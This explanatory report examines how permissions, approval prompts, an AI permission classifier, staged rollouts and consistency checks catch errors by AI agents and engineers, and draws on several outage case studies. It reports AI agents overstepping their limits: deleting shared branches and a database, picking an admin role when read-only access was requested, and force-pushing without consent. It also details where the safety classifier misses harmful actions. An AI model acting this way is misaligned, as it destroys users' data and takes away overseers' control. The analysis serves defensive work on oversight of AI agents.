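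Greenlight may help with some of these gaps. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that it looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. At PocketOS, for example, an agent could both read a file containing a token and send requests to Railway. Teams can also see which past calls a new rule would have blocked. This gives them a fair estimate of the false-positive rate but a much poorer one of the false-negative rate, because a company's records will contain few disasters.

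Garman went further, and ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes him as saying that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. He is right that an agent can't break a specified rule if every action passes through the check. But misinterpretation is still possible, because a language model translates the company's prose into formal rules and can misread it, as can the people who approve the result. KBY Technologies says more carefully that "deterministic" describes how Greenlight enforces the rules, not whether they are the right ones.

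Garman also argued from arithmetic. An agent that errs in 0.1 percent of steps, he said, has only about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. The exact figure, if the errors are independent, is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

But a rule check removes only the errors that break a rule. If half of them do, the remaining error rate is 0.05 percent a step, and the chance of a clean run is

0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.61.

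That is a real improvement, but about four runs in ten still contain an error. The figure of one half is invented, as nobody has published a measured one for Greenlight. The airline Delta and the other companies that AWS named were mostly still planning to use it.

*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that companies will supposedly need to test each rule only once. One test may be enough to establish whether an agent can break a rule, but companies have to recheck whether the rule is still right each time their systems change.

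### What narrow permissions cost

The case against narrow permissions starts from the fact that nobody knows a task's needs in advance. For a script this is a weak objection, since an engineer can read the code and list what it does. An agent chooses its commands as it goes, and small gaps in its permissions add up over a long task. Suppose that each action has a 0.5 percent chance of needing a permission that the agent lacks. The chance that a task of 100 actions stops at least once is

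1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39.

So a policy that fits 99.5 percent of actions would interrupt about two tasks in five. After repeated interruptions, whoever looks after the agent will be tempted to widen the policy. Abdelwahab gives a similar explanation for the PocketOS token, which is that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

Permissions are harder to narrow for repairs, because the engineer often doesn't know yet which system is at fault. If each access request takes five minutes and the engineer has to check six systems in turn, narrow permissions add half an hour to the outage.

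Diagnosis and repair mostly don't need the same permissions, though much of this objection assumes they do. The team that runs the service behind Kiro investigates its alarms with a Kiro agent, which has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. Sai Srinivas Somarouthu, a developer on the team, reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026) that 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls are read-only and that the rest "can be gated".

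In his main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's answers were stalling halfway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with links to the queries behind each claim and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do. In another case, also with read-only credentials, the agent traced 96.5 percent of a model's errors to two of the isolated groups of servers that handled requests, and found a fault in another team's system. Broad read-only access was enough for most of the work that people usually cite as the reason for granting broad permission to make changes.

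An agent with those permissions could not have deleted the Cost Explorer environment. The gate need not add much work, since at 3.1 percent it would apply to about six calls in an investigation of 200.

This one example is limited evidence. Somarouthu works on the product he praises, and the percentage measures calls rather than risk, so the remaining 3.1 percent may carry nearly all of the danger. The agent's job also requires unusually little write access, because it diagnoses faults and leaves the repair to an engineer. An agent that moves databases or installs new versions would need to write far more often.

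Reading isn't always harmless either. The PocketOS agent gained the ability to delete by reading a file that contained a token. Somarouthu calls the reads safe and reversible, which is true of looking at a log, but a read-only role that covers files containing tokens effectively grants whatever permissions those tokens carry. A company that wants to give its agents wide read access therefore has to move the credentials somewhere else first.

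## Do approvals and checks before execution stop harmful actions?

Even the narrowest permissions allow some harmful actions, such as removing the live booking site's address instead of the retired site's. An approval gate can block such an action just before it runs. The number of harmful actions it blocks depends on what the reviewer can see and how many harmless requests they must review for each harmful one.

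### Four ways to check a command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and tried to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, but the agent had permission to delete the ones on the server too.

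A second person could review the command before it runs. A colleague might know that another team still needs one of the branches, a fact that no permission system records. AWS made this kind of peer review mandatory after the Cost Explorer outage. When the operator is an AI agent, the reviewer is usually the user who set the task, who may not know what the command does despite knowing what they meant.

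A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. Here it might list 40 branches on the shared server, and a user who expected to delete five local ones would notice. Like a confirmation message, the list does little against mistakes, because someone who wrongly believes that all 40 branches are obsolete will find nothing odd in it. Some programs can't produce such a list because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

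A fixed rule checks a proposed change against a condition written in advance, such as "delete no more than ten branches at once". Fatigue doesn't affect it, but it covers only what its writer foresaw. The software also has to recognise which commands the rule covers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort 120 agent tools by what they could do, using only their descriptions and input formats. Based on that sorting, a rule that banned one category of action would have missed 14 percent of the tools in that category and blocked 4 percent of the tools outside it. Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous tools, so the error rates on ordinary tools may be lower.

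The last option is to have a model check whether the user's request authorises the command. It could detect that "clean up old branches" doesn't mention the shared server, even if nobody had written a rule about branches. But the model can be wrong, and its decisions can be harder to predict than the result of a rule.

### What people approve

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file incidents involving AI agents and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 reports, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A dry run would have addressed the problem of uninformative prompts, but not that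 of automatic approval.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts, up from the 93 percent Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate does not by itself show fatigue, because if one request in 500 is harmful, a perfectly careful reviewer would still approve 99.8 percent of them.

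As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts turned off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew was an evaluation, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked with the coding agent in an environment made for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.)

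The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

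One might hope to do better by having a person check whatever the classifier lets through. The study's figures suggest that this would add little. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Together they would have stopped

937 + 6 = 943

of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent. The classifier missed 116 commands. If the testers had caught their usual 13.6 percent of those, they would have caught about 16, not 6. The numbers are small, but it seems that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

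There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 percent directly to engineers at work:

- Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it designed the comparison.
- The testers had no stake in the code. Someone who has spent a year building a database may look harder at a command that deletes it.
- The study gives no false-positive rate. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

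The first two points could make people look worse than they are, but their effects would have to be very large to account for the gap of 75 percentage points. Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of AI agents, accepted the main finding. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that "Confirmation fatigue is real" but pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run. He wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's other claims, which were about planted instructions.

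### People do better in some studies

Yan's participants caught far more. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. No attacker was involved, so the study is directly relevant to overeager actions.

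Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants blocked only 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions and approved the rest.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. This group blocked the least, about 40 percent. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

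Some of these approvals may not be errors. In the group that reviewed every action, 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21 percent allowed a public post about the user's travels. People may have found the call useful, even though Yan counted it as exceeding the task.

Several differences could explain why these people caught more than Anthropic's testers. Seven of the 18 actions they saw were suspect, while Anthropic's testers saw one suspect prompt in a whole session. They also had no coding to do, and their prompts described each action in plain language. The effects of these differences can't be separated using these studies, but a later experiment directly varied the information people were given.

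In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

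| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

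More information clearly helped, but it took reviewers about twice as long. It is less certain that the summary was better than the log. After adjustment, the estimated difference was 7.9 percentage points in the summary's favor, but the data are compatible with anything from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. The summary was no better than the log for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

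Planted instructions caused the unsafe requests in this study, but the result probably applies to errors too, because a reviewer would face the same problem if the agent had put the raw rows in the file by mistake. It's less clear whether the result would hold over a working day, because the volunteers made only 12 decisions. The fuller display adds about 17 seconds per decision, or 14 minutes over 50 prompts, and people who already click through short prompts may not read longer ones.

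*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Products offer more informative displays, such as previews of changed lines, for file edits but not for commands.

### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic backed up its experiment with data from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those that used the classifier.

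This supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production, and users who follow that advice will put their most dangerous work in the manual group, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3 percent of them is 63 harmful sessions. If they flag 3,000 classifier sessions, 2.4 percent is 72. The classifier would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. These counts are invented, and Anthropic doesn't give the real ones. The grading model may also have made errors.

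### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as it was in March 2026. Claude Code can read and search files without the classifier's review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits through version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files). The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder in two stages.

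1. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
2. If the first stage flags the action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons through it before deciding.
3. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

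The classifier compares the action with more than 20 default rules against things like mass deletion, disabling logs, and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch.

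The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier, and removes the results of earlier commands because attackers can plant instructions there. This makes some errors harder to catch. If an agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked it up or guessed it. Anthropic has since filled one such gap by telling the classifier whether a project has unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

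By contrast, OpenAI says the reviewer model in its coding agent, Codex, usually receives command results and the agent's visible updates, and can look up missing facts itself, though it rarely does. This should help the reviewer trace where a job's name came from, but it also exposes it to the agent's mistaken account. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received this extra material. OpenAI reports that its reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests in internal traffic. Because real traffic contains so few dangerous cases, OpenAI tests safety mainly on synthetic ones.

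In Anthropic's own tests, the two stages together had a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent on 10,000 real actions from its employees' ordinary use. They missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions, a false-negative rate of 17 percent. With so small a sample, the true false-negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. It could also be higher for errors in general, because the 52 came from cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, and a classifier may be more likely to miss harmful actions that nobody noticed.

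In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly accepted loosely related consent as permission. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project's code), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the code's shared history without the user's agreement. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

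Independent testing points to the same weakness. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent tasks that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. The classifier missed a much larger share of harmful actions than Anthropic had reported, partly because agents made some harmful changes by editing project files, which it doesn't review. It also blocked more harmless actions. Ji and colleagues attribute these differences to the kind of task and don't regard them as contradicting Anthropic's figures. Anthropic has changed the classifier since their test in April 2026. The outside tests that Anthropic commissioned covered attacks, so they don't show how well the newer version handles errors.

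### How many blocks are correct?

A false-positive rate of 0.4 percent sounds negligible, but harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them are harmful. The two stages together stop 83 percent of the harmful ones:

20 × 0.83 ≈ 17.

They miss the other three or so. They also block 0.4 percent of the 9,980 harmless actions:

9,980 × 0.004 ≈ 40.

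The classifier blocks about 57 actions, and 17 of those blocks, or 29 percent, are correct. The rest are false alarms, even though it correctly allows 99.6 percent of harmless actions.

The first stage alone has a false-negative rate of 6.6 percent and a false-positive rate of 8.5 percent. The table compares the first stage with the full system, then shows results for different numbers of harmful actions.

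| Check | Harmful actions in 10,000 | Stopped | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 20 | 19 | 1 | 848 | 2% |
| Both stages | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 | 29% |
| Both stages | 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 40 | 4% |
| Both stages | 200 | 166 | 34 | 39 | 81% |

The second stage removes about 808 false alarms and lets through about two more harmful actions. If a person spends one minute on each false alarm, the second stage saves 13.5 hours, so it is worth having unless each extra harmful action takes more than about six and a half hours to fix. Restoring a wrongly deleted branch probably takes less time than that if someone has a copy, but rebuilding a production database without a backup takes far longer. It would therefore make sense to use only the stricter first stage for the few actions that nobody can reverse.

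A false alarm usually delays the work by less than a minute, because the agent tries another route by itself. But after 20 refusals in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5 percent, harmless actions alone would reach that limit after about 235 actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4 percent. OpenAI similarly says it accepts more misses in its code-reviewing model because people bypass a check that is slow or raises many false alarms.

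All of this depends on the assumed figure of 20 in 10,000. The SNARE benchmark gives some idea of how much the real figure might vary. Qu and colleagues found that the rate of overeager runs differed almost twelvefold between combinations of product and model, from 4.8 to 57.2 percent. Those percentages don't belong in the table, because the scenarios were built to provoke such behaviour and the study counted runs rather than single actions. But if real rates vary even half as much, the share of blocks that are false alarms could be quite different at two companies using the same classifier. At the company with the more careful agent, nearly every block would be a false alarm, so its engineers would have more reason to turn the classifier off.

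### A safeguard with a bug

On 4 October 2021, a single command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. According to Facebook (2021), somebody issued the command during routine maintenance of its backbone, the network of fibre-optic cable that joins the data centres. Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair or upgrade it. The command was meant to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it took down every connection.

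Facebook had a tool that audited such commands to stop this kind of mistake, but a bug in the tool let the command through.

A second automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller facilities run servers that translate its web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. A facility that can't reach the data centres stops announcing its location to the internet, on the assumption that its own connection is faulty. That is sensible when one facility has a problem, but this time they all lost contact at once and stopped announcing their locations, so nobody could find Facebook even though these servers were still working.

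The failure also broke many of the tools that engineers would have used to investigate it, along with the separate network they kept for emergencies. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that the outage lasted seven hours and that employees were locked out of their offices.

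Facebook has never explained what the bug was. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a company spokesman declined to add to the original account. So outsiders can't tell whether the tool wrongly approved the command, crashed before it finished checking it, or never received it. If the tool crashed, the remedy would be to refuse any command it hasn't explicitly approved, but that wouldn't help if it had approved this one.

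The person who issued the command wanted to measure something, and a reviewer who saw it described as an assessment would have had little reason to object. A rule that exempts "read-only" commands works only if those commands change nothing.

Preventive checks need regular testing because nobody complains when one fails to refuse a command, just as nobody complains about having surplus permissions. Harmless commands run normally whether the check works or not, so without tests, a fault stays hidden until a dangerous command arrives. The team that maintains the check can test it by sending commands it should refuse, in a copy of the system where they can do no harm. If the team tests once a month and a fault appears at a random time, the check will be broken for about two weeks on average before anyone knows.

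For a fixed rule, a handful of well-chosen tests may be enough: a removal just under the limit, one just over it, and one with a missing number. A classifier's answers are less regular, so it takes many more. If its true false-negative rate is *p*, the chance that it blocks all of *n* independent test commands is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A check that misses 1 percent of harmful commands has about a 5 percent chance of catching every one in a test of 300. A team would therefore need to test about 300 harmful commands without a miss before it could be reasonably confident that the miss rate was below 1 percent. Anthropic's set of real overeager actions contained only 52.

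### When a person's approval still works

Anthropic has been making the classifier the default reviewer since August 2026, and its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, gives it as the starting mode for interactive sessions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, and it described the March version as no substitute for careful human review of such changes. This is consistent with the tester study, which measured how people handle a stream of prompts, not careful review of a few requests.

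The number of requests is the easiest thing to change. Testers caught more than three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts, though even the early rate was only 17 percent. If rules and a classifier handle routine commands, a person might get two requests a day instead of 200. Reducing the number isn't enough by itself, since participants in Yan's second group had only ten decisions to make and still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. The request also has to show what the user originally asked for and what the action will change. A dry run is most useful for showing what will change.

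People also seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its permission prompts. Many of the plan rejections are presumably about design preferences rather than safety, but the high rate suggests that users read the plans. A reviewer can see from a plan to move a database that the old copy will be deleted before anyone has tested the new one, whereas the deletion command alone looks like an ordinary last step. Approval covers only what the plan lists, so something still has to stop the agent if it departs from the plan.

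The reviewer's knowledge of the system matters too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which code reviewers' biggest difficulty was understanding the changes, and a later study in which developers who found an agent's code unfamiliar sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a speaker who worked on OpenAI's code-reviewing model reports that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge review comments on code they didn't maintain. Sending approval requests to whoever is free gets quick answers, but the engineer who maintains the database is more likely to know that the payroll program still reads a table somebody wants to drop.

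## How soon can monitoring and consistency checks catch an error?

The damage from an error that has passed every permission, approval and check depends largely on how long the error continues. That time has four parts: the wait until the error has a visible effect, then until an alarm fires, then until someone understands the cause, and then until the harmful change stops.

An outage in July 2025 shows all four. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for its customers' websites. It also runs 1.1.1.1, a free service that looks up the numerical addresses of sites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a configuration change on 6 June accidentally listed 1.1.1.1's own addresses under a new service. The new service was not yet in use, so the error had no effect for 38 days. On 14 July a second change made the whole network reload its settings, and Cloudflare's data centres stopped announcing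 1.1.1.1 to the internet. Traffic began to drop at 21:52. Alarms went off at 22:01, engineers began restoring the old settings at 22:20, and traffic was back to normal at 22:54.

If an error does *r* units of damage a minute during one part of the delay, and that part lasts *t* minutes, the total damage is

*r*₁*t*₁ + *r*₂*t*₂ + *r*₃*t*₃ + *r*₄*t*₄.

In July the first part lasted 38 days, but *r*₁ was zero, so all of the damage fell in the remaining 62 minutes. The repair took 34 of those minutes. Restoring the settings brought traffic back to about 77 percent of normal almost at once. But about 23 percent of the servers had automatically removed settings they needed, and the system that puts such settings back normally works in stages over several hours. Staging can slow a repair as well as a bad change, so engineers tested the repair in a few locations and then sped it up.

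A wrong deletion may do nearly all its damage at once, as at PocketOS, where it took nine seconds. A faster alarm can then only shorten the outage that follows. But damage can also build up unnoticed. If a program writes 200 wrong prices an hour and the first customer complains after two days, there are already 9,600 wrong prices.

### A staged rollout in numbers

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests and engineers send 1,000 of them to a new release. Normally 0.1 percent of requests fail, so a sound release should produce about one failure. A faulty release that makes 1 percent of requests fail would produce about ten. The engineers set an alarm to fire at five failures.

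A sound release can still produce five failures by bad luck, and a faulty one can produce fewer than five. If failures are rare and independent, their number roughly follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* failures when the average is λ is

e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!.

A false alarm means five or more failures when the average is one:

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 percent.

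A miss means four or fewer when the average is ten:

e^(−10) × (1 + 10 + 50 + 166.7 + 416.7) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

| Alarm fires at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 failures | 8% | 0.3% |
| 5 failures | 0.4% | 3% |
| 7 failures | 0.01% | 13% |

The best threshold depends partly on how often the company releases software. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported more than 50 deployments of a single system in one week. At that pace, a threshold of five would cause a false alarm every five or six weeks, and a threshold of three would cause about four a week.

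If the engineers released the faulty version to everyone at once, it would cause 900 more failures than usual. The trial catches it 97 percent of the time, after about nine extra failures. If nothing else stops the release in the other 3 percent, the average is

0.97 × 9 + 0.03 × 900 ≈ 36.

Three quarters of that average comes from the rare misses, so a second stage is worth adding. Among 10,000 further requests, the faulty release would cause about 100 failures instead of ten, and an alarm would almost always detect the increase. The average then falls to about 12 extra failures.

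The trial needs 1,000 requests, however long they take to arrive. If the trial receives 1 percent of traffic, a service that handles 1,000 requests a second collects them in 100 seconds. A service that handles 100,000 requests a day needs a full day, so its engineers must either wait or expose a larger share of their customers to the trial.

### Faults that a trial misses

The alarm performs well in this calculation because the fault makes failures ten times as common. A fault that only doubled the failure rate, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, would set off the same alarm about 5 percent of the time.

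Some faults affect only one kind of request. Suppose that a release breaks every order above £10,000 and that one request in 10,000 is such an order. The chance that the trial includes even one is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.10,

and a single failure wouldn't reach the threshold anyway. Engineers can count large orders separately or send artificial ones during the trial. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. They list low traffic among the reasons for late detection and recommend alarm thresholds that adjust to how busy each part of the service is.

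A longer trial doesn't help if nothing in it triggers the fault. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), in which the software company Ventrata reproduced Google's incident report, describes an example. On 29 May 2025 Google added new code to the program that checks customers' usage limits, and installed the new version region by region. The faulty part ran only on a certain kind of policy data, and no such data existed during the rollout. On 12 June a policy change with blank fields went into the database. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere.

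Google had released the program in stages but sent out the data all at once. It has since promised to send out such data gradually, leaving time between steps to notice problems. It also said that a feature flag, a switch for turning new code on in one region at a time, would have exposed the fault during testing.

Silent faults are even harder to detect. A release that charges every customer 1 percent too much tax causes no failed requests, so counting failures will never reveal the error.

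### Comparing a system with what it should be

A consistency check can find a silent fault because it compares the system's state with a rule, a declared target or an independent record.

Many companies keep a written declaration of how their systems should be set up, and a program compares it with the actual settings. Suppose an engineer opens a network port by hand during an emergency and forgets to close it. The declaration lists the port as closed, so the next comparison reveals the difference. If the program runs once an hour, it detects the open port half an hour after the engineer opened it, on average.

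Other checks test a rule that must always hold, as Clark and Wilson's integrity verification procedures do with a ledger's totals. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents that run networks and cloud services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out that network engineers have mature tools for testing whether a change would break a rule about which machines can reach each other. Bilal and colleagues consider it harder to apply a change without temporarily breaking the rule. Temporary violations can also cause false alarms in a bank. A check that runs after money has left one account and before it reaches the other will find money missing, so it has to read both balances as of the same instant.

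Comparing two independent records can also reveal an error. If the sales system lists 500 units of a product and a count of the shelves finds 480, at least one number is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

Finally, an engineer can compare a system's state before and after a change. If a customer table has 1,204,000 rows before a move to a new database and 1,203,100 afterwards, the missing 900 rows are an error unless the engineer meant to drop 900 closed accounts. The check therefore has to account for intended differences. Equal counts wouldn't prove that the move had worked, because some rows could still be garbled.

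None of these comparisons helps if the check reads the same wrong source as the change. If someone types £1.50 into a price list instead of £150 and a program copies the price to the online shop, a check that compares the shop with the list will find a perfect match. Comparing the new price with last week's sales would expose the mistake. In Cloudflare's July outage, the declared settings were also wrong and the network followed them exactly, so comparing the two would probably have found no error. A test from outside that tried to use 1.1.1.1 would have failed at once.

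A power failure at one of Google's data centres in London shows that duplicating a check doesn't make it independent. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the building had two supply lines, A and B, and generators that were supposed to start if both failed. On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut line A while line B was switched off inside the building for repairs. The generators had two controllers, one active and one on standby, which ran the same logic and read the same sensors. Those sensors measured line B on the street side of the open switch, where it was still live, so both controllers registered the building as having power and the generators never started.

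The batteries ran out within minutes. The same false reading had also blocked the staff's attempt to switch to another supply remotely. The engineers have since set the controllers to check the switch's position as well as the voltage. No operator's command set off this failure, but a company that runs two copies of one checking program on one database has the same weakness.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

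In November 2025 Cloudflare had what it called its worst outage since 2019. One of its products scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, meaning an automated program rather than a person. The model that calculates the score reads a file of "features", the traits it uses as evidence. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and software sent it to every server in the network. Cloudflare (2025) describes how this went wrong:

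1. At 11:05 engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of underlying tables to which they already had indirect access. The purpose was to control access more finely.
2. The query that built the file asked for a table's columns without naming a database. After the change it found the table in two places and returned many columns twice.
3. The file normally listed about 60 features. The new one listed more than 200, which was the most that the servers had reserved memory for.
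4. The servers' software had no way of handling the resulting error and crashed, so visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

Each server checked the limit of 200 features only after the file had spread everywhere, and then crashed when it could have kept using the previous file. The file should have been checked when the query produced it. Comparing it with the file from five minutes earlier would have shown that the number of features had more than tripled. Cloudflare has promised to inspect files it generates itself as strictly as it inspects data from customers.

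The engineers were changing the database gradually, but this didn't limit the damage because a bad file from one changed part of the database still went to the whole network. The gradual change also made the fault harder to understand. The query sometimes ran on a changed part and sometimes on an unchanged one, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Internal errors rarely behave like that, so the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down at the same time by coincidence, which some of them took as further evidence.

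Part of the fault would not have set off an alarm that counted error pages. Servers running an older version of the software stayed up but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

A month later, *Code Orange* (2025) described how Cloudflare released software and configuration differently. New software went out in stages, starting with Cloudflare's own employees, and an automatic system reversed the release if its measurements looked wrong. Configuration changes skipped these steps and reached 90 percent of servers within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant delivery is rarely necessary, although there was some reason to deliver the bot file quickly, because attackers change their methods quickly and a file that is replaced every five minutes can't go through a day-long trial.

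By May 2026 Cloudflare was rolling out most configuration in stages, and servers were to keep the last working file if they couldn't read a new one. Cloudflare says a repeat of the November fault would reach only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible for a file that crashes servers on arrival, but less certain for a readable file with wrong values, because the staged rollout would catch the error only if someone had chosen to monitor a measurement those values affect.

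### AWS, October 2025

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. The addresses change constantly as AWS adds and removes equipment, so AWS automated the updates. One program, the Planner, writes numbered plans that list the current addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to apply the latest plan, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

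According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the automation failed in the Northern Virginia Region late on 19 October in the following way:

1. One Enactor took a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
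3. The second Enactor began deleting plans that were much older than its own. At the same moment, the first Enactor finally applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address, replacing the newer one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now the one in force. DynamoDB's directory entry became empty, and the system was left in a state that prevented every Enactor from correcting it.

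The first Enactor did check the age of its plan, but it checked once, at the start, and by the time it made the change the answer was out of date. The check needed to happen at the moment of writing:

apply plan *p* only if number(*p*) > number(plan now in force).

Two further checks would probably have prevented the empty entry even if the old plan had been applied. The clean-up could have skipped any plan in use, and the directory could have rejected any change that left a working service's main address blank. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans, but it didn't specify what that protection would be.

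AWS restored the directory entry after two hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. Monitoring caused some of the further disruption. The outage had delayed the network settings for new virtual machines, and an automatic health check began testing these machines before their settings arrived. Healthy machines failed the tests, so the system repeatedly took them out of service and put them back. AWS's alarms detected the problem at 6:52 in the morning, and engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36. AWS is now limiting how much capacity the health check can remove at once, much as it limited its engineers' removal tool after the S3 outage.

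### Where the time went

The companies' reports make it possible to compare the four parts of the delay, at least roughly.

| Outage | Error to visible failure | Failure to alarm | Alarm to cause | Cause to main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | 14 days | Up to 2 minutes | About 8 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Cloudflare, July 2025 | 38 days | 9 minutes | Up to 19 minutes | 34 minutes |
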